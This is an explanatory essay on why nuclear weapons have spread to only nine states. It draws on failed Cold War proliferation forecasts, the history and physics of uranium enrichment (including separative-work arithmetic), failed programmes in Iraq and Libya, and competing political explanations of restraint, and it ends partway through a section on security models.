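# Nuclear Weapons as an Exception to Technology Proliferation: Arsenals, Near Misses and How Far They Are Contained

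## What containment means and why nuclear weapons are called the exception

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that draws its explosive energy from atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones during the Second World War and dropped two on Japan in August 1945. Jet engines, radar and electronic computers came into use in the same decade, and today practically every country has all three. Eighty-one years after the bombings, only nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces* that these states have about 12,187 warheads in total.

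Writers on dangerous technology often return to this contrast because people usually assume that a powerful invention will spread whether or not anyone wants it to. If the bomb is an exception, it matters why, and how complete the exception is.

### The weapon, and who has it

The energy comes from fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough of the right material is packed closely together, this chain reaction runs through it in roughly a millionth of a second. Hydrogen bombs, which can be far more powerful, use a fission explosion to set off a second reaction in which light nuclei fuse.

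Very few materials will sustain such a reaction. In practice a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, both known as fissile material. Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, so bomb-makers have to raise that share, a process called enrichment. Uranium counts as weapons-grade when about 90 percent of it is uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it from uranium, and a chemical plant then separates it from the used fuel.

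Both routes overlap with generating electricity, so a country can acquire the technical means to make fissile material without having built a bomb. Specialists call this nuclear latency. A threshold state has gone further and has most of what a weapon requires, and it could finish one quickly if it chose to. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge.

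*Proliferation, Nuclear*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein in the Encyclopedia of Military Science, gives dates for when most of the nine nuclear-armed countries got the bomb. A first test is usually the best available marker, though it fits some countries badly. Israel has never admitted to having the bomb, and the year listed for it below is the one Robichaud gives.

| State | Year | What the year marks |
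|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | First test, followed within weeks by use |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1949 | First test |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | First test |
| France | 1960 | First test |
| China | 1964 | First test |
| Israel | 1967 | Secret construction of a bomb; no declared test |
| India | 1974 | A test that India described as peaceful; it declared itself a nuclear power in 1998 |
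| Pakistan | 1998 | First test, probably well after it had a weapon |
| North Korea | 2006 | First test |

South Africa would be the tenth country on the list, but it ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled the six weapons it had built. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil when the USSR collapsed. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme, so interest has been wider than the short list above suggests.

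All of this concerns horizontal proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. The record looks quite different for vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of arsenals in states that already have them. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

### A rule and a partial exception

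Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, that technologies spread as a rule. The book describes 24 general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe. Attempts to stop such technologies have mostly failed. Brad Worley's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *The Coming Wave*, mentions one of the book's examples, the Ottoman Empire's unsuccessful effort to restrict printing in Arabic. The first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs count three-quarters of the book's text as support for the first claim.

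*An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines containment as an "ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. Stopping a technology from spreading, which Suleyman says is possible in some circumstances, is only one form of containment. The definition also requires the ability to restrict a technology where it already exists and, in the extreme case, to end it. Since containment is an ability, a technology that stays rare because nobody wants it would not count as contained.

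Nuclear weapons are the book's partial exception. Suleyman says this is because they are extremely expensive and difficult to build, governments frightened by their obvious destructiveness deliberately worked together to limit them, and luck prevented disaster on several occasions. He takes little comfort from this, and in the excerpt he even uses the bomb as an example of lost control, writing that its architects could no more stop a nuclear war than Henry Ford could stop a car accident. A reviewer in Raspberry Pi magazine was surprised by the claim that nuclear weapons are the only technology ever successfully restricted, and thought the supporting examples were cherry-picked. The objection to "only" is fair, but it doesn't settle how well nuclear weapons themselves have been contained.

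Robichaud reads the same history more hopefully. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, once paraphrased Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first bombs, as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Robichaud answers that "the possible is not inevitable". In his account, knowledge of how to build a bomb spread early, and Pakistan and North Korea showed that dedicated countries could build one despite being poor. Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto spoke of being willing to "eat grass or leaves" to get the bomb. If these countries could succeed, many richer ones could have as well. Robichaud concludes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons because the great majority of governments weighed the costs and benefits and decided against building them, and almost all of them kept to that decision.

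The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Suleyman uses luck to explain why nobody has started a nuclear war by mistake. Robichaud is mostly explaining why so few states have the weapons, and he concedes that efforts to limit the arsenals of the states that do have them were less successful. They do disagree about cost and difficulty. Those obstacles can delay a programme, but they cannot explain why Canada and Sweden have no bomb while North Korea does. Forecasts from the early 1960s are useful evidence on this point, largely because they were wrong.

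### The forecasts that failed

Hardly anyone expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to be as low as nine. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed declassified American intelligence estimates and work by independent experts, and found that between 1949 and 1964 an overwhelming majority of studies treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Most of the reasoning started from whether countries were able to build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had so far resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. He was generalising from very few cases, since only four countries had tested a bomb when his pamphlet appeared.

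The National Planning Association, an American research body, tried to be more systematic that same year. It ranked countries on indices of technology and industry and concluded that twelve could produce two to four plutonium weapons within five years. France and China had tested by 1964, and India did so a decade later. The other nine (Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland) never built a weapon. This does not refute the study, which estimated only what countries were capable of, but it was a mistake to treat that estimate as a guide to which of them would build weapons.

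The most famous warning came from President John F. Kennedy. Asked at a press conference on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a treaty banning nuclear tests, Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the bomb. The actual totals, counting Israel and India's 1974 test, were six in 1970 and seven in 1975. But Kennedy was arguing for a treaty, and he was describing what might follow if diplomacy failed. Later accounts tend to omit this condition. Yusuf also wrongly has him predicting 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states.

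The warning drew on a secret memorandum that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent Kennedy a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces its estimates. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Many others could follow soon afterwards, because the cost might fall by a factor of two to five. Only two of the eight had the bomb by 1973, and India and South Africa acquired it later, bringing the total to four.

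The memorandum's estimates for individual countries are more useful than its headline number. For each country, McNamara estimated how long a first test would take and, separately, how strongly the government wanted a weapon. The table lists every country for which he gave a number of years, with the outcome added.

| Country | Years to a first test | Motivation, as McNamara rated it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
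| China | 0–1 | High | Tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | No weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Weapon in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | No weapon |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | No weapon |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | Low | No weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | No weapon |
| Egypt (then the United Arab Republic) | Over 10 | Moderate to high | No weapon |
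| Brazil | Over 10 | Low | No weapon |

Technical readiness was a poor guide to which countries would build the bomb. Canada was closer to having one than Israel, and Sweden was level with Israel. Motivation was a much better guide. McNamara rated the motivation of three of these governments above "moderate". Two of them built the bomb, and the third, Egypt, was the only one of the three he thought was more than ten years from being able to. His rating for India was clearly wrong, though he had attached the right condition to it. Ten countries and a set of rough ratings can't prove much, but they are consistent with Robichaud's argument. The public heard none of this in March 1963, because Kennedy didn't distinguish between states that could build a weapon and states that wanted one.

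American intelligence analysts did draw it, three months later. In the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), they judged that eight countries besides France had the means to develop a working nuclear force within ten years. They believed that only China had actually started, and that Israel would probably try unless outsiders deterred it. A minimal programme, yielding one or two small bombs a year, would cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion and $20–30 million a year after that. They wrote that politics and military needs would probably matter more than national wealth or technical skill. The names of the eight countries stayed secret for a long time, and in 2004 Lavoy presumed that they were the same as McNamara's. But the version the CIA released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. Although the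 CIA's estimate was more careful than McNamara's, it left out South Africa, which later built six bombs.

Some forecasts underestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, two British writers, argued in 1962 that the right incentives could keep capable states from building weapons, and they named India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as examples of restraint. India and Israel now have nuclear weapons. Beaton became more pessimistic after China's test, and by 1966 he thought there could be as many as 32 nuclear states by 1995. American intelligence had also underestimated the Soviet Union. Yusuf notes that in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test, it still put the most probable date in the middle of 1953.

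The danger may still have been real, because frightened governments can act in ways that make the forecast false. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that officials who feared civil reactors would lead to bombs adopted policies that made a hidden weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions against it more costly. On this account, their fear was at least partly a self-defeating prophecy. Some people at the time hoped for this outcome. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which reported to President Lyndon Johnson after the Chinese test, advised that a major American effort had some promise of halting or slowing the spread.

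Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, is more critical of the forecasters. He argues that American experts and officials have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that leaves them able to imagine little except applying old policies faster or harder. If that view was wrong from the start, and most governments never much wanted the bomb, then policy deserves less credit for limiting its spread, and what is called "containment" may be a lack of demand. Effective policy and weak demand would both lead to a small number of nuclear-armed states, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the total of nine without looking at the histories of particular countries.

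### Four questions

A complete explanation of why there are nine nuclear states would still cover only part of Suleyman's definition of containment, because what happens to existing weapons is a separate matter from who else acquires them. South Africa is the only state that built its own arsenal and then dismantled it entirely. The other nine states that built arsenals still have them.

The parts do affect each other. The analysts of 1963 expected accidental detonations to become likelier as more countries ran weapons programmes, partly because safety measures are expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with". They added that in some circumstances such an accident might even set off a nuclear exchange. Still, success in one respect can sit alongside failure in another, as it did in the 1980s, when few states had the bomb and two of them had tens of thousands. Whether nuclear weapons are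 contained is therefore best taken as four questions:

1. Spread: do states that lack nuclear weapons acquire them?
2. Growth: do the states that have them build more, or better ones?
3. Control: do the weapons stay in authorised hands, and do they explode only when someone with the authority to order it has done so?
4. Use: does any government fire them, whether by design, in the confusion of a crisis, or because of a false warning?

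## Why fissile material is hard to make, and how that barrier has weakened

Whether nuclear weapons spread to new states depends first on whether those states can get fissile material, which has been harder to obtain than the knowledge. *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and the Proliferation "Danger Zone"* (2020) notes that basic design parameters are in the open literature, while Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) calls producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon. Spending on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first bombs, fits this. Its most expensive part was K-25, a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Wellerstein's *Inside K-25* (2013) puts the plant's cost at about a quarter more than that of the entire Hanford site, where the project made its plutonium.

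Laderman, Gough and colleagues (2026), in *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*, compared North Korea with nine other nuclear programmes and found that the supply of fissile material largely determined how fast each one moved and how big it became. Twenty years after its first test, North Korea is still short of material, though its growing enrichment capacity may soon ease the shortage. But we can't infer from a large supply how many weapons a government will want. China has enough material for around 1,000 warheads, and outside experts think it has about 620.

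### Secrecy and the first Soviet bomb

The United States tried to protect its early lead by keeping the work secret and controlling uranium ore. By the end of 1944 its officials knew that the German bomb programme had made little progress, but they feared a Soviet one. They set out to secure rights to every significant known deposit.

Secrecy failed early, when spies who volunteered out of political conviction gave Moscow a reasonably complete picture of what the Manhattan Project had tried and what had worked. Sources released after the Cold War complicate historians' long-held assumption that this explained how quickly the Soviet Union got the bomb, as Wellerstein explains in the Encyclopedia of Military Science. Soviet administrators didn't fully trust the stolen data and made their own scientists reproduce it. The first Soviet bomb was delayed mainly by a shortage of raw materials. So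 even a state with excellent information about a working design had to wait until it had the material to build it.

American analysts also based their forecast of the first Soviet bomb on materials, and they still got the date wrong. One intelligence estimate, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that the Soviets could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors. But the plutonium for the test of 29 August 1949 came from a graphite reactor near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

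The official forecast put the first Soviet test in mid-1953 and allowed for one as early as mid-1950, but even the earlier date was too late. According to a CIA history, the analysts hedged such judgments heavily and called their figures for future Soviet production educated guesswork at best. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date three days before President Truman announced the Soviet explosion, which had happened more than three weeks earlier.

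### Two ways to make the material

Uranium-235 and the far more common uranium-238 are the same element, so ordinary chemistry can't separate them. An enrichment plant has to exploit the difference in their weight, which is little more than one percent. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each pass separates very little, so a diffusion plant needs an enormous number of passes, and the pumping uses a great deal of electricity. A gas centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. One machine produces very little enriched uranium, so plants link many together.

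Plutonium can be separated chemically from the uranium it forms in because it is a different element. But a country needs a reactor to make it, and the used fuel is so radioactive that workers have to process it by remote control behind heavy shielding.

In 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, compared reactors with centrifuges as ways to make bomb material. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), reactors had a proven record, but they needed more labour, more uranium and more specialised equipment, and they were hard to hide. The commission's staff found the centrifuge "slightly more attractive", although nobody was then known to have run even two of them connected together.

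### How much of the work is already done at 60 percent

Enriching uranium to 60 percent uranium-235 takes nearly all the effort needed to reach 90 percent. News reports describe uranium stocks by this percentage, which gives a misleading impression of how far a country still has to go, because 60 percent sounds like two-thirds of the way to 90.

The physicist Paul Dirac worked out how to measure this in 1941. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains, he assigned a "value" to every mixture of isotopes and judged an enrichment machine by how much value it adds. For a mixture in which a fraction x is uranium-235, the value of each kilogram is

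V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

This has nothing to do with price. V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. Natural uranium, which is almost pure uranium-238, has a value of 4.87, and 60 percent uranium has a value of only 0.08. The effort of enrichment, called separative work, is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the total value of what went in:

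S = P·V(x of product) + W·V(x of waste) − F·V(x of feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. The waste counts because removing uranium-235 from it took effort. Since V has no units, separative work is measured in kilograms, and one kilogram of it is called a separative work unit, or SWU. An MIT course note treats the cost of an enrichment job as proportional to the number of SWU.

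Suppose a plant starts with natural uranium, at 0.711 percent, and discards its waste at 0.3 percent. To make one kilogram at 60 percent it needs about 145.3 kg of natural uranium and leaves about 144.3 kg of waste. The value of the waste is 5.77 per kilogram, so the work is

S ≈ 0.08 + (144.3 × 5.77) − (145.3 × 4.87) ≈ 125 SWU

(The last digits depend on rounding, because the formula subtracts one large number from another.) The same calculation for one kilogram at 90 percent gives about 193 SWU. But a country that already has 60 percent uranium can start with about 1.5 kg of that instead. Producing those 1.5 kg already took 188 of the 193 SWU, so the last step takes fewer than five.

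| Uranium-235 content | Uranium-238 per kg of uranium-235 | SWU to make 1 kg from natural uranium | Share of the work for 90 percent already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 140 kg | 0 | 0% |
| 4% (typical of reactor fuel) | 24 kg | 5 | 66% |
| 20% | 4 kg | 38 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.67 kg | 125 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 0.11 kg | 193 | 100% |

The second column shows why. Enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and nearly all of it has gone by the time the uranium reaches 60 percent. If a plant spent a year making a stock at that level, the same capacity could enrich it to weapons grade in about nine days, not counting any time needed to adapt the plant. Even making ordinary reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a civilian enrichment industry starts with a large advantage. Choosing a different waste level would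 change these figures somewhat, but not the pattern.

Inspectors use a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of fissile material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, sets it at 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. The 25 kg includes only the uranium-235, so at 60 percent enrichment, one significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium.

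The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites. That uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities.

A government with ten significant quantities still has to turn the material into weapons that work, and this can go wrong too. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, recalls that American intelligence agencies in the 1990s concluded from North Korea's plutonium stocks that it had already built one or two weapons. North Korea did not test one until 2006, and that test fizzled.

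### From Oak Ridge to a school cafeteria

The wartime approach to enrichment was impossible on a small scale. K-25 was supposedly the world's largest factory under one roof when it was built, and the Oak Ridge operation used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Later plants were just as conspicuous. Physics Today described the one at Paducah, Kentucky, built in 1954, as 30 buildings covering 74 acres. At full capacity, the American diffusion plants together needed 6,000 megawatts, enough to supply Minnesota. A reactor doesn't need power on that scale, but it gives off heat that has to be removed. Syria's attempt to build one in secret ended when Israel bombed the site in 2007.

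Centrifuge plants are much easier to hide than diffusion plants. Wood and colleagues put the power use of a typical centrifuge plant at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a food-service building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Infrared cameras can't pick it out, and from outside it can look like any other industrial building. Because so little gas escapes, air sampling can't detect a plant more than a few kilometres away, and inspectors would already need a good idea of where to look.

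Centrifuges might have arrived much earlier. The Manhattan Project considered them but dropped them because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped the Soviet Union develop a simpler and more reliable machine. After his release, American officials persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, which he did between 1958 and 1960. The Atomic Energy Commission then had a contractor, Union Carbide, try to build on his work. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make all the parts themselves and had a group of centrifuges working together.

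Union Carbide had already told the commission in February 1960 that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could supply a few weapons. The company estimated that such a plant would need four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. It expected an industrial country such as Sweden to need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium, a country such as Israel or Brazil six and a half, and a non-industrial country such as Egypt eight, with foreign help. In 1964 it raised the estimates for the first two groups to eight and nine years for countries working without knowledge of American developments. It still didn't rule out any of these countries, although the poorest would need advisers and imported equipment.

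The commission's staff wanted to classify the technology and control its export, but West Germany, which had the most advanced programme, was researching it openly, so, as one official pointed out, American secrecy would achieve little. Later secrecy didn't contain the technology either. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and took them home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. He later sold the technology to other countries.

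R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, draws the strongest conclusion from this history. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny them. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his description of a minimal plant, which a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. K-25 produced far more than this plant would, but a country seeking its first bomb doesn't need that much.

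Kemp draws his evidence from the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen of them succeeded without outside help. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up with what had once been state of the art. He thinks export controls can delay a programme and keep it from building the best machines but can't stop it, and that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

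The thirteen are good evidence that centrifuges don't depend on a few suppliers, but weaker evidence about what poor countries can do, since they include industrial ones like Italy and Sweden. Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya, the cases that most worried Western governments, all relied on foreign designs, foreign engineers or both. Perhaps they could have managed alone and accepted help because it was faster. But some of them failed even with help, and Kemp's critics emphasise these failures.

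### Programmes that failed anyway

Hymans found that newer nuclear weapons programmes have been slower than older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the bomb had become easier to build. All seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began after 1970, only three had a bomb by 2012, after an average of about 17 years. Six had failed, and Iran's programme was unresolved.

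Hymans blames management. A weapons programme depends on large numbers of scientists and engineers who cooperate, think for themselves and report problems honestly. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to bully them instead. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of Iraq's centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The engineer thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. In the rush, the expensive rotor cracked on its first test. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium.

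The slowdown is real, but it has other possible causes. The early group included the richest and most scientifically advanced states in the world, and most of them had no inspectors to hide from, whereas later programmes usually did. Hymans replies that inspections and export controls only became formidable in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began, which is a fair argument against attributing all of it to them. His remarks on Iran are less convincing in hindsight. He took comfort from the fact that it had needed 25 years just to start accumulating 20 percent enriched uranium, which was "not even weapons grade", but each kilogram of that uranium already represented about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, as the table above shows.

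Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used archives and fieldwork to study the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer (2016) agrees that weak institutions crippled both, but describes more chaos than tyranny. Neither dictator understood nuclear science or knew how the work was going. In Libya, scientists often didn't turn up, and the government had so few that it couldn't simply fire them. They worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without making progress. When inspectors arrived after Libya gave up the programme in 2003, they found much of the equipment it had bought from Khan still in its packing crates. According to Braut-Hegghammer, this was partly because staff feared the unreliable electricity supply would break it.

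The two scholars disagree about Iraq. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it had begun to make progress after a reorganisation in the late 1980s, and that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait. If she is right, bad management delayed Iraq by years but wouldn't have stopped it. The Libyan case is much clearer, and Kemp himself accepts it. He told MIT News that states still need to know how to run a research programme, and that weak institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. He adds that technical obstacles can make such weaknesses worse, so export controls may work best against the states least able to get around them.

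North Korea is the hardest case for the organisational argument. It was poor, under threat of attack, and ruled by the kind of personal dictatorship that supposedly ruins weapons programmes. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) concludes that, under most theories of proliferation, it had little chance of success. Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation in Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018). Kim Jong Un made the programme his top priority and protected its scientists from his purges, and the country had been building up its own expertise since the 1960s, when China reduced its support. Only this expertise can explain the first bomb, because Kim came to power in 2011, five years after the first test. The explanation is still plausible, and it suggests that a repressive state can build a competent nuclear organisation if it has enough time.

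For decades, neither the machines nor the management has been much of an obstacle for well-run industrial states. Italy and Sweden each developed centrifuges on its own, and neither built a bomb.

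## How many states tried to build the bomb, and why most stopped

Italy and Sweden both considered building a bomb and decided against it, as did many other countries. Bleek lists thirty-one countries that explored the idea and sorts them by how far they went. Ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Published summaries of Bleek's paper differ slightly on how many launched a programme. Harvard's Belfer Center gives seventeen, while Gudbergsdottir, writing for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek teaches, gives sixteen.

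By either count, twenty-one countries explored a nuclear weapon but never got one. Fourteen or fifteen of them stopped before they had a programme, and the other six or seven started one but did not finish it. Because most stopped so early, bombing raids and botched engineering cannot explain most of the restraint.

### What the counts include

The totals depend on how researchers define each category. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), a dataset based on Bleek's work, has three levels. A country is considering weapons if its leaders explore whether a bomb is possible and desirable, or if they build up relevant capabilities without a dedicated programme. It is pursuing them if it has an active programme, even one that aims only at the ability to build a bomb at short notice. It possesses them once it has a nuclear device it can deliver, so India's 1974 test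 did not by itself make it a possessor. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine don't count as possessors either, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons on their soil. South Africa does count, which brings the number of possessors to ten.

Researchers still disagree about individual countries. Jo and Gartzke record no weapons programme for Australia, whose work in the 1950s was part of a British-led project, or for Egypt, whose ambitions in their view never became one. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, lists both among the countries that explored weapons. Without the three countries that inherited Soviet warheads, its list also comes to thirty-one, but it omits Syria, despite the secret reactor there.

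Another well-known count also comes to thirty-one, but it covers countries that had plants for enriching uranium or for reprocessing used fuel to separate plutonium. For *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) began with the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor and searched the public record on each. They accepted a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only after at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such plants. Thirty-one countries remained, with 241 plants between them.

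| What a country did | Number of countries | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Explored a nuclear weapon | 31 | Bleek |
| Launched a weapons programme | 16 or 17 | Bleek |
| Acquired a weapon it could deliver | 10 | Bleek |
| Had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, 1939–2012 | 31 | Fuhrmann and Tkach |
| Had such a plant with a military purpose | 22 | Fuhrmann and Tkach |
| Built at least one such plant in secret | 21 | Fuhrmann and Tkach |

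The two groups of thirty-one overlap but are not identical. Canada has separated plutonium but is not on Levite and Dalton's list of explorers, while Indonesia is on the list but never had either kind of plant. More countries have had military plants than have had weapons programmes, probably because Fuhrmann and Tkach count a plant as military if the armed forces had any part in building or running it.

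Their measure is also generous in counting countries that had only a single laboratory. About 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, and Yugoslavia never had anything larger. Still, the measure improves on earlier estimates of how many countries could build a bomb, which ranged from 34 to 69. Many of those estimates relied on general signs of industrial and scientific strength. One index gave Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela the highest possible score for 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 countries that have had latent capacity. They write as if these were in addition to the ten that built weapons, but the figure makes more sense as a total that includes those ten.

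### Threats, politics and prestige

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) argued that the usual explanation of why some countries built the bomb and others didn't was dangerously inadequate. Under this explanation, which Sagan called the security model, a state builds the bomb if it faces a serious military threat that it can't meet in any other way, and otherwise does without. Most American officials and scholars in the 1990s thought this was obvious.

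The model fits the order in which countries got the bomb. The Soviet Union was responding to the United States. Britain and France were responding to the Soviet Union, China to American threats in the 1950s, India to China, and Pakistan to India. A state too weak to build its own weapons can rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection. Sagan objects that this history is too easy to write, because scholars start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards until they find a threat that "must" have caused it. The leaders who made the decision are poor witnesses, because they want people to believe they acted in the national interest.

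India is Sagan's main counterexample. After China's test in 1964, India neither started a crash programme nor made a determined search for a nuclear-armed protector, though we would expect one or the other if the test had made an Indian bomb a necessity. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of its estimated cost of $42–84 million. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one and claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, excluding the reactors. Shastri compromised by approving preparations for a "peaceful" explosion, but Bhabha's successor cancelled them.

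The scientists tried again in the early 1970s with Indira Gandhi, who approved the 1974 test. Her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the test, and her foreign minister 48 hours before. Nobody asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. Gandhi's popularity had fallen to a record low amid recession and riots, and it rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan concludes that the case best fits a domestic politics model, in which scientists, officers and politicians who would gain from a bomb form a coalition strong enough to get one.

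This is good evidence about why India tested when it did. It doesn't show that India would have built a bomb if China hadn't, since Bhabha's lobby would have had a much weaker case. Farago (2025) makes a similar point about the whole debate in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that politics and norms matter but that security concerns shape both.

In Sagan's remaining explanation, the norms model, nuclear weapons are symbols of what a modern state should be. He compares them to national airlines, which many poor countries set up, profitable or not, because they thought a proper country had one. A bomb could carry similar prestige. Once most countries had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, building one could instead mark a country as an outcast. Sagan doesn't think such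 norms spread through the strength of ideas alone. This one needed the backing of the most powerful states, which saw an advantage in it.

Argentina and Brazil show how hard it is to separate the explanations. Both had programmes in the 1970s that might eventually have produced weapons, and in 1990 they jointly renounced them. They had not fought each other since 1828, which is consistent with the security model, but that was just as true when they started. Argentina had even lost a war to a nuclear power, Britain, in 1982, which ought to have made a bomb more attractive. By 1990, however, civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries, and the new governments' supporters among banks and exporters wanted access to foreign markets more than expensive nuclear projects.

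### Pressure from outside, or a lack of interest

In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, the Yale political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs (2014) keep security as the main explanation but add conditions to it. They code each potential nuclear state by the threat it faced, its strength compared with its enemies, and the protection it had from allies. They conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without firm guarantees from allies have found the bomb essential to their security. Strength matters because a stronger enemy may attack before the bomb is finished.

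Two epigraphs in Debs and Monteiro's later book, *Nuclear Politics* (2016), fit this argument. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Bhutto, who had once talked of eating grass to get the bomb, said in 1974 that Pakistan would not divert vast resources to a nuclear programme if it had the conventional arms it needed.

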